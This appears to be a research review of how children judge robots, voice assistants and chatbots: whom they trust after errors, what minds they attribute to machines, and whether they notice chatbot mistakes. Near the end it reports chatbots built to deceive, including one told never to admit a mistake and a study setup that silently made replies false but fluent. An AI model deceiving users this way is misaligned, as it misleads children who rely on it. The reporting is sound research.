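*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) used a game to test how 168 American children aged 4 to 7 respond when a partner fails after a run of successes. Each child played eight rounds over Zoom with a filmed partner, either the robot Nao or a woman called Anne. In each round, the child saw a strange object and three invented names, heard the partner's guess, made a choice and immediately learned the right answer.

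The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, one version of the partner said "oops I made a mistake", another added "I am so sorry", and the third pointed at the child and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one."

A child who ignored the partner would match its guess about a third of the time, because there were three names to choose from. In the first round, before the children knew anything about their partner's ability, 61% followed the woman and 62% followed the robot. Trust in both then rose at similar rates. After a single error, most children still followed the partner in the next round (57% to 68%, depending on the group). After a second error, the figure dropped to between 25% and 43% in five of the six groups. In the sixth group, whose human partner had boasted about misleading the children, only two of 28 still followed her.

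Overall, whether the partner was human or robot made no reliable difference. Differences appeared only when the researchers looked at age and the partner's reaction together. When the robot only admitted its mistake, the odds that a child would follow it afterwards roughly halved with each year of age. The pattern changed when the robot apologised, and the 6- and 7-year-olds trusted it more than the woman who had apologised in the same words.

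Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children take a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere, because they don't expect machines to apologise. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because these analyses were exploratory and each group had only 28 children before the researchers divided it by age. The best estimate is that the apology made the odds of following the robot about three times as high as the odds of following the woman, but the plausible range is from almost no difference to ten times as high.

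If the effect is real, it is slightly worrying. The robot apologised and then got every remaining answer wrong, so the children who forgave it did worse. An apology is useful evidence if whoever gives it tends to do better afterwards, but a designer can easily add one to a robot's script without making the robot more accurate.

Children responded more sensibly to the partner that mocked them. After two errors, they were less likely to follow it than to follow a partner whose errors were accidental. The 168 adults who played the same game recognised the partner's malice but kept following it about as much as they followed the other partners. After the woman had twice said she had given them the wrong answer, 54% of the adults in her group still took her next suggestion.

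Between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game, the share of rounds in which players followed their partner fell by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. Despite the paper's title, the comparison with adults combines human and robot partners, so it shows that 6- and 7-year-olds give up on an unreliable partner faster than adults do, but not that they judge robots especially harshly.

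Giving up faster isn't obviously better. By the final round, the partner had been right four times out of seven (57%), while a blind guess would be right 33% of the time. Following the partner still made sense for someone who thought its errors were random, but not for someone who thought it had broken. Flanagan and colleagues suspect that adults are slower to lose trust because they have seen more people and machines that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In this game the partner had changed permanently, which favoured the children. The adults' patience would often work better with a search engine that is occasionally wrong, though following a partner who has just admitted to misleading you is hard to defend.

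In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) also tested how children respond when a partner fails and then recovers. Ninety-four Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 or 9 guessed which of two boxes hid a doll. Each child played with the robot Nao on one day and with a human on another, and the partner always guessed first. The researchers counted how many turns each child took to start copying the partner, to stop when the partner's guesses were wrong, and to start again when they were right. They converted the counts to a scale from 0 (low trust) to 8 (high trust).

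Trust was about 1.2 points lower after the failure than at the start, for both human and robot partners. The type of partner made no difference in the main analysis. When the researchers accounted for children's theory of mind, 3-year-olds appeared to trust the human about one point more than the robot, while 7-year-olds appeared to trust the robot 1.3 points more than the human. The result for the 3-year-olds is especially uncertain because the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error.

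Children with better theory of mind copied both partners less, which makes sense because neither partner could see where the doll was. A child who understood this had no reason to treat a lucky guesser as an expert. The game therefore measured children's willingness to go along with a partner more than their judgment of what the partner knew.

### What a speaker or search engine can know

Children also trust machines more about some subjects than about others. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Chinese children aged 4 to 6 either to name strange objects or to work out the customs of an invented ethnic group, such as what to wear to its festival. They told the children that a smart speaker called Xiaoai and a woman both knew the answers, and asked which one they wanted to consult.

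Overall, the children preferred to ask the speaker. The preference was stronger at 6 than at 4, and stronger still among 30 adults. Children were slightly less keen to ask it about customs than about objects (d = 0.14). In a second experiment, with 90 children aged 3 to 5 and another 30 adults, Li and colleagues varied the informants' accuracy. The preference for the speaker disappeared when it gave wrong answers, although 3-year-olds were less sensitive to accuracy than the older children.

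As children get older, they distinguish more clearly between what such devices can and cannot answer. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2024), in *Can we Google That?*, questioned 205 American children aged 4 to 12 about Google search, Amazon's Alexa and the internet as a whole. The children heard short stories in which someone used one of these sources to find out something, such as where a film star was born, when a friend's birthday was, whether it would rain on Sunday or which film would win an award in ten years. They then said whether the source could answer questions like that in real life, and how sure they were.

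With age, children became more likely to say that the devices could answer questions about celebrities and the near future, and less likely to say so for ordinary people and the distant future. Children under 6 were divided over what the devices could answer, but were generally confident in their opinions. The oldest children also thought that the internet as a whole was more likely than Alexa or a Google search to have information about an ordinary person. This distinction is reasonable, since a friend's birthday might be on a social media page even if a smart speaker wouldn't find it.

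In an earlier study by the same researchers, children aged 7 to 10 thought that questions about the future were harder to answer than questions about the past or present, but that Google could answer them better than a person could. In another of their studies, children turned to a voice assistant for facts more often as they got older. By about age 7, they recognised that a person was a better source of personal information about somebody else. Children under 6 were more likely to think that an unfamiliar smart speaker would have this information than that the person's own friend would.

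Children can learn what a search engine is good for without understanding how it works. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch cite a study in which some middle-school pupils drew Google as a group of people feeding answers into a computer. They also cite evidence that children can use past accuracy to choose between computers or web pages, but don't always notice that a page is wrong and sometimes keep trusting an online source that has misled them.

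Children may also assume that robots know more about some subjects than others. In a master's thesis at Oxford, *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, Mao (2025) tested 107 Chinese children aged 4 to 6 on object names, physical science, life science and mathematics. Each child heard a robot and a human disagree, with the robot accurate for some children and the human accurate for others. The children generally preferred the accurate informant, especially for object names. In physical science, however, they tended to choose to ask the robot even when it had been inaccurate, and then to accept the human's answer.

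Mao also found that when the robot was accurate, children with better theory of mind trusted it less. Mao interprets this as caution, but because the robot was right, the more cautious children learned less from it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict comes from comparing experiments with different designs. Some test whether a child believes a single informant, while others test which of two informants the child prefers. For example, a child might accept 60% of the new names given by an inaccurate woman, 40% of those given by an inaccurate robot and 90% of those given by an accurate robot. Tests with one informant at a time would show that she is more forgiving of the human. But if she had to choose between the inaccurate woman and the accurate robot, she would probably choose the robot. One team could therefore correctly report that she favours people, and another that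 she favours machines.

Age explains much of the remaining variation. The younger half of the Singaporean sample and the Chinese preschoolers, who were just over 4 on average, were lenient towards an inaccurate human. Flanagan and colleagues found no general difference between human and robot among children who were almost 6 on average. In Canada, 3-year-olds did not side with an accurate robot, but 5-year-olds readily did. These results suggest that children excuse many mistakes at 3 because the speaker is human, and far fewer by 5.

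The younger children in the experiment by Stower and colleagues don't fit the pattern, because they were the most drawn to the robot. Parents guided their children through that study at home, which might have affected some choices, and a talking robot may be more exciting at 3 than at 6. But the Canadian children also watched a talking robot on a screen, and the 3-year-olds did not prefer it. Neither age nor the number of informants explains this difference.

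Whether children met the informants live or on film doesn't clearly explain the differences in results either. Di Dio and colleagues used a live robot and Flanagan and colleagues a filmed one, and neither found an overall difference between robot and human. Film could still matter because it may remove more of a person's responsiveness than a robot's. A filmed person can't smile back at a child or notice the child's confusion, but a scripted robot might not do these things even in person. A good test would show the same robot and the same person to some children live and to others on film.

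It is unclear whether culture explains why some children were lenient towards an inaccurate human. The two experiments that found clear leniency took place in Singapore and China, but in both, each child saw only one informant and many of the children were under 5. Other Chinese children preferred a smart speaker to a woman, and those in Mao's thesis mostly chose whichever informant was accurate. The samples also don't represent whole countries. In the American word game, for example, 98% of the children's main caregivers had a college degree.

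Subject matter clearly affects whom children ask, but it can't explain why the preschool robot experiments conflict, because nearly all of them used object names. It matters more for how far the results generalize, since a 5-year-old who learns the word "toma" from Nao might still prefer to ask a person why a friend is upset.

### From scripted robots to present AI systems

Using a script makes it easier to compare how children treat robots and people. Nao and a woman can say the same words and make the same movements, so if children treat them differently, the difference probably comes from what the children think of robots and people. A chatbot that composed a new reply for each child would make this comparison much harder. The finding that 5-year-olds will learn from an accurate machine rather than an inaccurate person, whatever the machine's shape, is therefore solid, and there is little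 reason to expect children to refuse an AI system's help merely because it isn't human.

The experiments are a poorer guide to how children will respond to an AI system's mistakes. A 3-year-old can tell that a robot is wrong when it calls a cup a dog. Present AI systems are more likely to mislead children about things they don't already know, so a child may never learn that the answer was wrong. The preschool experiments also used informants that were always right or always wrong at first, whereas a real system's reliability varies by subject. Even in the word game, the child found out within seconds whether each answer was right.

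Some of the findings may also be out of date. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, before modern chatbots were available, and they expect children's views of machines to change with experience. A belief that is correct for one device can also be wrong for the next. The older children in the American study had good reason to think that Alexa couldn't tell them a friend's birthday, but an AI agent with access to the family's calendar and messages might well be able to find it, and might include it in a form.

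None of these children gave a machine a task to carry out. The 3-year-olds in the pointing experiment and the children in Mao's thesis could choose to ask the robot without committing to its answer, because they also heard from a human before they decided. A child who asks an agent to email a climbing club may not hear a second opinion before the agent sends the message.

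## What kind of agent do children think an AI system is?

A child who lets an AI agent write to a climbing club relies on her idea of what the agent is. She may see it as a tool, as a clever machine that feels nothing, or as something close to a friend. These ideas have roots in infancy, when children already treat some moving things as having goals.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews research on whether infants understand actions as directed at goals. In an experiment published in 1998, Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. Infants as young as 6 months looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy in the usual spot than when it grasped the same toy in a new spot. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so they had apparently expected the hand to keep reaching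 for the same toy. 9-month-olds showed no such pattern when an object about the size of an arm, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

In other experiments, though, infants attributed goals to things that looked nothing like a person. Csibra and his colleagues showed them a cartoon of a ball jumping over a barrier to reach another ball, and then removed the barrier. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer if the ball still jumped than if it took the straight path. They did not look longer at the jump if the barrier had stood behind the ball from the start, so that jumping had served no purpose. In another cartoon, a big ball chased a small one without catching it. Twelve-month-olds were surprised if the small ball then stopped and the big one went past it.

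Infants seem to look for efficient pursuit of a goal. At 12 months, they also attribute goals more readily to an object that starts moving on its own than to one launched by something else. A third cue is contingent response. Twelve-month-olds will turn to follow the "gaze" of a non-human object if it reacts to their sounds and movements. Csibra thinks that infants use this third cue to recognize that something is communicating with them, and that they use a separate mental system to work out goals. An AI agent usually has no body to move, but it answers when a child types and keeps working until a task, such as filling in a form, is complete, so it may well trigger both systems.

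Attributing a goal to something doesn't require attributing a mind to it. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that 1-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to its end state and to the obstacles in the way. An infant can use this to predict that a ball will take the short route without supposing that the ball wants or believes anything. An older child who says that an agent "is trying to find me a club" may likewise be attributing only a goal, so researchers also ask children directly about thoughts, feelings and choices.

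### Thinking, feeling and moral standing

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the humanoid robot Nao and Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children watched a video, about 20 seconds long, of each device doing its usual job. They were asked, for example, whether the device could think, feel pain or get scared, and whether it was okay to hit it. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (no, or okay to hit) to 3 (a lot, or very much not okay).

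The answers fell into three clusters: having experiences such as hunger, pain and fear; having a mind that can think and tell good from bad; and deserving moral treatment. On a scale where 1 means "a little bit", the average rating for mind was 1.19 for Nao, 1.06 for Alexa and 0.66 for Roomba. For experiences, Nao averaged 0.83 and Roomba 0.35, with Alexa close to Roomba. Some children apparently think a machine can have feelings without a body, since those who thought Alexa had a mind also tended to think it could get upset, but were not much more likely to think it could be ticklish or feel pain.

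Moral treatment scores averaged about 1.9 for all three devices. Children objected to hitting a vacuum cleaner almost as much as to hitting a humanoid robot, even though they attributed almost no feelings to the vacuum cleaner. Some probably thought of it as property. One 10-year-old opposed yelling at a device because its microphone sensors might break, while another opposed it because the robot would "actually feel really sad". A child's objection to hitting a machine is therefore weak evidence that the child thinks it can suffer.

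All three kinds of belief declined with age. Ratings of mind fell by about 0.16 points a year, or more than a point between ages 4 and 11. But age made no reliable difference to whether children judged each device to be more like a computer or a person. Children of all ages placed Alexa and Roomba well towards the computer end and Nao a little closer to the middle. So a 5-year-old who says that Alexa thinks may still know that it's a machine.

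Some children had tested their beliefs. A 6-year-old said Alexa couldn't get upset because she had tried it, and Alexa had replied, "I'm not sure about that." These interviews took place before modern chatbots reached the public. Today's chatbots can discuss being upset at length, so the same test might now lead a child to the opposite conclusion.

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared 415 children with 156 adults. In one experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard stories in which someone pushed Drew to the ground or called Drew a mean name. Depending on the child, Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children rated the robot 2.19 for abilities such as memory, planning and self-control, close to the boy's 2.26. For feelings such as fear, hunger and happiness, they rated the boy 2.50, the robot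 1.75 and the bear 1.25.

Adults who heard the same stories thought the robot had many mental abilities but mostly rejected the idea that it could feel. They gave it 1.79 for memory, planning and similar abilities, but only 0.34 for feelings, about the same as they gave the bear. Children seem to move towards this view as they grow up. Among 148 children aged 5 to 10, the gap between the boy and the robot widened with age, about one and a half times as fast for hunger and fear as for self-control and knowing right from wrong. Older children also found it more acceptable to mistreat the robot. Children's beliefs about feelings predicted this judgement better than their beliefs about self-control.

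The exact ratings deserve less confidence than the trend. Children rated Reinecke and colleagues' robot more than twice as high for feelings as children of about the same average age rated Nao in the interviews. The questions differed somewhat, but the stories may also have affected the ratings. Children who hear about a bullied robot named Drew may answer as they would about a character in a picture book.

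Reinecke and colleagues worried about this kind of pretending, so they gave another 151 children something to lose. Each child had four tokens to exchange for a prize and could give some to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Children who thought that a recipient had more of a mind gave it more tokens, and older children gave the robot fewer than younger children did. But some children also gave tokens to the rock, perhaps because they were playing along even though they lost tokens by doing so, or because they wanted to look generous in front of the experimenter.

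Children's judgments of fairness follow a similar pattern. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which 273 children aged 4 to 9 heard about someone who gave a leftover item to a child rather than throw it away, leaving another recipient with less. The children thought this was fairer when the recipient with less was a robot than when it was a child. In the second experiment, which included a video of the robot's mechanical movements, they also expected the robot to be less upset, and older children distinguished more sharply between robot and child.

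Few of these children were teenagers. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn at a game and put it in a closet, despite its spoken objections. According to Reinecke and colleagues, the 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see the robot as having a mind and moral standing. The decline apparently continues into the teenage years, at least for scripted robots.

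### Which kind of mind do children follow?

In three studies with 287 children aged 6 to 9, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested whether children want different things from a machine that thinks and a machine that feels. They showed the children pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour, and described what each could do. The Mind robot could figure things out, remember, make choices and talk. The Heart robot could feel happy, sad and loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The Body robot could get hungry, tired and sick and could feel pain. A fourth robot had none of these abilities.

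In one of the studies, the researchers also said what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. These 96 children then rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"):

| Robot | How nice? | How smart? | Want to learn from it? | Want to be friends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Body | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
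| None of these | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

Children under 7 did not clearly distinguish the Mind and Heart robots on niceness or intelligence. From about 7, they rated the Heart robot nicer and the Mind robot smarter. They wanted to be friends with both about equally, so a child's wish to befriend a machine doesn't show whether she admires its abilities or expects it to care about her.

Another 96 children had to choose whom to follow. Half of them heard pairs of robots give different names to an unfamiliar object, as in the selective trust experiment. Children aged about 7½ and older chose the Mind robot's name for the object over the Heart robot's more often than chance, at least 63% of the time. Younger children showed no clear preference.

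The other half answered a social question. Two robots had each given some stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none, and the child said which robot's gift she would match. Children showed no preference between the Heart robot and the Mind robot at any age. They didn't prefer the Heart robot to the Body robot either, choosing it 52% of the time across both kinds of question, which is no better than chance. From about age 8½, they followed the Mind robot over the Body robot on both names and gifts.

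The result for names is convincing because children learned words from the robot they had rated smartest. The social result is much harder to interpret. The children never heard how many cookies each robot had given, so even a child who trusted the Heart robot's kindness could not tell whether it had been generous. They also heard only what each robot could do and answered no comprehension questions, so some may have assumed that the Heart robot could think as well. Children might have chosen the Heart robot more often if they had been asked whom to go to for help with an unkind friend.

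### Could it have done otherwise?

A machine might have a mind but no choice in what it does. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard showed 32 American children aged 5 to 7 a film about either a small robot or a boy named Billy. The film explained that the robot's programming made it play science games, or that Billy, the son of scientists, always played them. The children then predicted which type of game, science or history, the robot or boy would play in three situations.

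When nothing stood in the way, nearly all the children predicted that both the robot and Billy would play the science game. When the science game was broken, most expected both to switch to history. When playing the science game would hurt another child's feelings, the children expected Billy to switch but were about evenly divided over whether the robot would.

The researchers also asked whether the robot or boy "chose to" or "had to" play the predicted game. Answers were at chance for both, except that when the science game was broken, most children said both had to play the other game. These 5- to 7-year-olds did not treat the robot as having less choice than the boy in general, but they were less sure that it would change what it did for somebody's sake.

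Only 32 children were divided between the robot and the boy, so a few different answers could have erased this contrast. It is also unclear why children doubted the robot. They may have thought that it didn't care about the other child, or that it cared but couldn't override its program. A child with either view might expect an AI agent to find another way when a club's website fails to load, but not to notice that an email sounds rude.

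In *The minds of machines*, researchers also asked 127 children about choice, describing Roomba running over someone's toe, Alexa saying something that made a person cry, and Nao doing each of these things. Few children thought the harm was deliberate: 3% for Roomba's toe accident, 7% for Nao's, 24% for Alexa making someone cry and 19% for Nao doing so. Yet between 74% and 84% said the machine could have chosen not to do it. They treated the harm as an avoidable accident, much as one might treat harm caused by a person who wasn't looking.

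Older children were less likely to think that the machine had a choice. Children up to about age 9 said more often than chance that it could have avoided the harm, but 10- and 11-year-olds did not. One 7-year-old already thought similarly about Roomba: "basically it has to move no matter what."

When a machine did something harmless that its program required, such as cleaning only the bedroom, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that it had done so on purpose, even though they were less likely to say that it had a choice. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir suggest that older children take "on purpose" to mean "by design". If so, a 10-year-old who says that an agent chose a club on purpose may mean that the agent's designer intended the choice.

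### Programmers, companies and blame

Children could blame the machine, the person controlling it or the people who made it. *Children’s psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, a thesis on 5- and 7-year-olds, found that stronger signs that a robot was acting by itself led children to see more intention in what it did, and that this affected how accountable they held it. In *A New Frontier of Responsibility*, Macko (2024) asked children aged 3 and 5 who was to blame when a robot harmed a human partner. Whether the robot was autonomous or controlled by someone made little difference to their answers, but their beliefs about what the robot could perceive helped predict whom they blamed. These results hint that autonomy affects blame only once children see it as a sign of intention, which the youngest may not do.

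Children can more easily blame a person holding a remote control than a programmer they have never met. In *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding*, Druga and Ko (2021) studied what happens when children do some of the programmer's work. Over four weeks in Massachusetts, 52 children aged 7 to 12 met Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo, and then trained their own AI models. They gave one model examples of funny and serious messages until it could tell them apart, then used it to make an on-screen character look happy or thoughtful. They also trained a model to recognise hands showing rock, paper or scissors, and added more pictures when it got one wrong.

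Druga and Ko conclude that the children grew more sceptical of the devices as they began to attribute agency to the people who program them. Training models themselves showed the children that the machines depend on people. One child, aged 6½, said she had thought that computers "knew stuff" once somebody invented them, and was surprised to find that they "got taught". Others tried to confuse their models by showing them pictures of dogs in sunglasses, and enjoyed being in charge when it worked.

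The evidence for a shift to the programmer comes from the children's comments. Some of the clearest comments may have come before the training, since Druga and Ko drew on discussions at the start and end of the project. They also had no comparison group, and snow cancelled the final session at one of the four sites. Before and after the project, children placed stickers to show whether they agreed with statements about each device. The clearest change was that more children said afterward that the devices would not remember them (p = 0.004). Fewer called the devices friendly (p = 0.017), but this narrowly missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01. Druga and Ko saw no change in whether children thought the devices told the truth.

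Children who knew that people program AI systems drew different conclusions about trust. One 8-year-old gave a reason to trust Jibo, saying that it is "programmed to always tell the truth". Another 8-year-old gave a reason to check Alexa, saying that "someone could have made a mistake in programming". A child of 7½ thought that the programmers had made Alexa so that "she acts nice", which is a reason not to take her manners as proof that she is nice.

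Training a machine can also make it seem more like a person. *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) describes preschoolers who trained small social robots. Afterwards, the younger children saw the robots as toys that were smarter than themselves, while the older children saw them more as people who were less smart than themselves. The children in Druga and Ko's study were mostly older, so age may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The preschoolers' robots were also designed as companions, and a child who teaches a friendly robot might feel like its teacher or older sibling.

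To judge whose purposes an agent serves, a child also has to think about the company that employs the programmers. Druga and Ko's sticker game included no question about who makes money from the devices, but some children were curious about who was listening. One 8-year-old asked, "Alexa, does everything you say really get texted to someone?" Alexa is a poor source for the answer because its response comes from the company that the child was wondering about.

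Most children in the Common Sense Media survey knew that a chatbot might use what they type to improve the AI, so many are aware that a company gets something from them. But they could still assume that the assistant's advice is impartial, because wanting their data is a different commercial motive from wanting to influence what they buy. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) mentions children asking Google to buy them more toys. These children understand that the device can get things from a shop, but they may or may not have wondered whether anyone pays for a toy to come up first.

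### Does having a mind mean being on the child's side?

A child could reason that an agent answers her, so it must be listening, so it must care about her, and so she can safely let it act for her. A 7-year-old in Druga and Ko's project voiced part of this reasoning, saying that Jibo "cares about me because when I ask him something, he listens". A 10-year-old didn't go as far, saying that Alexa had "more of a human personality" but no emotions. Infants also use responses to their own actions to decide that something is communicating with them.

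Some evidence suggests that children expect a robot with a mind to be kinder. Grigoreva, Crean and Tasimi found that children rated the Mind robot as nicer than the robot with no humanlike abilities (1.94 versus 1.56). But the difference is small, and the researchers described the other robot only by what it couldn't do, which might have made it sound unfriendly. Older children also rated the Mind robot as less nice than younger children did, while ratings of the Heart robot's niceness stayed about the same across ages. By age 7 or 8, children seem able to think of a machine as clever without thinking of it as kind.

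Brink and Wellman linked young children's trust in an accurate machine to seeing a mind in it, but Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi describe the research on this link as mixed. In their own experiment, children from about age 7½ accepted object names from the robot that could think. This shows that the children trusted its competence, but a robot can name an object correctly without caring about anyone's interests.

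Children in both rating studies rated the Heart robot the nicest, but other children followed it no more often than a robot that could only get hungry and tired. This counts against the idea that children follow whichever robot they think is on their side. It is strong evidence that seeming kind isn't enough when the question is about facts, but weak evidence about social choices, because the cookie question revealed little about kindness.

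Children who credit a machine with a mind can also suspect it of meaning harm. In *The minds of machines*, children who saw more of a mind in Nao were somewhat more likely to say that it had deliberately made a person cry (a correlation of about 0.26, after allowing for age). The link was weaker for Alexa and could be due to chance. A link makes sense because only something with a mind can mean harm. Children reason the same way about people when they mistrust a rival's hints in a game.

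Researchers don't yet know whether seeing a mind in an AI agent leads a child to let it act for her. None of these experiments used a machine that had interests conflicting with the child's or that acted on the child's behalf. In a better test, researchers would introduce two agents that are equally friendly and equally good at filling in forms, and explain that one earns its company money whenever a child joins certain clubs. They could then ask each child which agent has feelings and which is nicer, and watch which one she allows to press Send.

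## How do children judge chatbots that are fluent but sometimes wrong, and what makes them check?

Preschoolers who work out which of two women to trust are helped by already knowing what the familiar objects are called and by hearing the unreliable woman's mistakes one after another. A chatbot is much harder to judge because most of its answers are right, so a child may see dozens before she meets a wrong one. The wrong answers are usually plausible, and she asked because she didn't know the right one. Hesitation can warn a child that a person is guessing, but chatbots often state false things as firmly as true ones.

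Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, and a child can recognise a quarter of these errors. In 80 answers, she will meet four errors on average and notice one. The chatbot is right 95% of the time but will seem right to her almost 99% of the time, so she could trust it too much even if her trust matches the accuracy she sees.

Adults also struggle with such errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of how students deal with false statements that AI makes up, cites research in which medical trainees detected them with only 55% accuracy, and 44.2% in complex clinical material. The students in the study mostly mentioned invented facts and fake citations, which anyone can check by searching for the cited work. The study suggests that these may be the errors students catch most easily, not the ones chatbots make most often.

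### Answers that look right

An early study of children and ChatGPT found plenty of misplaced trust. For *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), Solyst, Yang and colleagues ran workshops with 26 American middle-school girls, only ten of whom had heard of ChatGPT. The girls saw screenshots of ChatGPT's answers to five factual questions and marked each one correct, incorrect or unsure. Three answers were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers on machine learning, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs.

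The girls marked these three answers as correct 59% of the time: 51% for the multiplication, 55% for the papers and 73% for the instructions. Some of the remaining judgements were "unsure", so the girls identified fewer than 41% of the errors.

Many of the children's reasons concerned how the answer looked. One girl believed the instructions because "it labels out the steps", and another trusted the list of papers because it gave dates. Others believed the multiplication because ChatGPT showed its working. But a chatbot's explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. The University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) describes AI Puzzlers, a game in which children can ask an AI to explain its solution to a visual puzzle. The explanation is often wrong even when the solution is right.

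A chatbot's working is useful to a child who follows it. In one of the two workshops, some girls spotted problems in ChatGPT's multiplication and did the calculation themselves, and others saw them doing it and joined in. In that workshop, 36% of the girls (about five of 14) marked the answer as correct, compared with 67% (about eight of 12) in the other, where few tried the calculation. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

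The girls became more critical once the researchers revealed the answers. One asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't multiply. Yet girls in the longer workshop later suggested therapy and curing cancer as future uses for AI. They may have expected the technology to improve, which would reconcile the two views. Solyst and colleagues did not test whether the girls would spot the next wrong answer, so the workshops show that what the girls said about ChatGPT changed, but not whether they got better at judging it.

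The girls also saw only screenshots, because the programme organisers were concerned about using ChatGPT live. Leading chatbots now solve much harder mathematics than long multiplication, so it would no longer be a good way to test whether children notice a chatbot's mistakes. But judging an answer by its numbered steps will probably remain a bad habit, because incorrect answers can have them too.

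Younger children can worry a lot about AI and still assume that it gets things right. *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes three technology lessons with 37 American fifth-graders aged 9 and 10. The children first imagined how AI could help them. Some wanted advice on tidying a room or planning their time, and others a partner for writing songs or rehearsing a play. A few wanted AI to do the whole job. One child hoped it would take over piano practice, freeing half an hour a day for painting or reading.

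The children worried mostly about school. They expected that pupils who let AI do their homework would learn nothing, fail their tests and might be expelled, and one predicted that such pupils would end up unemployed and starve to death. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) raises a similar concern, asking how children will learn to wrestle with a problem if AI supplies a polished answer right away. But several children assumed that the homework would be correct, with one saying, "Your homework won't have any wrong answers."

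In the last lesson, the children wrote their own criteria for rating six chatbots that the researchers had made for tasks such as cooking, homework and songwriting. Their criteria included accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness. They did not emphasise whether a person stays in control. Dangol and colleagues take this as a sign that the children may not yet have the skills to evaluate the risks of dependence. A simpler explanation may be that these chatbots suggested things like recipes and lyrics, and a child has little reason to think about control when nothing happens until she acts on the suggestion.

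### Chatbots built to be wrong

A child who builds a chatbot has to decide what makes one trustworthy. The 115 learners in the study by Ozturk and colleagues made 119 chatbots, giving each a purpose, a personality and rules. They also set four sliders, each running from 1 (low) to 3 (high) with a default of 2. The confidence slider changed only how sure the chatbot sounded. At the low setting, it began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and at the high setting it stated them without hedging. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its reasoning and limits.

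| School group | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The high-school students (aged 14 to 18) chose less confidence and more transparency than either younger group. None of the elementary pupils chose low confidence, and none of the high-school students chose low transparency. The differences are moderate (r = 0.39 for transparency between the elementary and high-school groups), and age may not be the cause. The youngest children attended a summer school, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest a six-week online programme, each with different lessons. The older students may have learned to value transparency on their course.

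Children can also choose a high confidence setting while knowing that sounding sure isn't the same as being right. One middle-school student had made a study chatbot and another that gave wrong answers. The student turned confidence "way up" for the wrong one, because it had to seem sure of itself, and chose medium for the study chatbot so that it would accept corrections. The student understood that a designer can make a false answer sound confident.

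Middle-school students made 34 hobby chatbots. Five gave wrong answers on purpose, and another five gave nonsense or went off topic. One student instructed their chatbot never to admit a mistake. A student who had built both a "false GPT" and a "science GPT" called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do".

"Trustworthy" here means that something fulfils its purpose. That is a sensible test for a student who builds a chatbot, because the student chooses its purpose. But when a child uses a company's chatbot, the company has chosen the purpose, and the chatbot could fulfil it and still mislead her. She would also need to know what the company wants and whether it suits her.

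Ozturk and colleagues don't say how many children use the word this way. They attribute the view to "some" younger students but quote only one who applied it to a chatbot built to be wrong. A high-school student also linked trust to how well a chatbot fits its purpose, so the idea may not be specific to younger children.

Many of the chatbots failed even by this standard. The researchers used an AI model to rate replies from 61 chatbots that the middle- and high-school students had made, and it rated only 45% of the messages as adequately serving the chatbot's stated purpose. Middle-school hobby chatbots followed their designs least closely, averaging 2.56 out of 4 across purpose, rules, personality and responsiveness. A student who trusted a chatbot because it seemed to do its job may therefore have trusted it too much.

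### Did the children notice planted errors?

Ozturk and colleagues also made some of the chatbots give wrong answers without telling the students. Whenever a student saved a chatbot's settings, a separate AI model graded the settings for clarity, specific rules and consistency. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to be false but still fluent. The errors stopped once the grades improved. Students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

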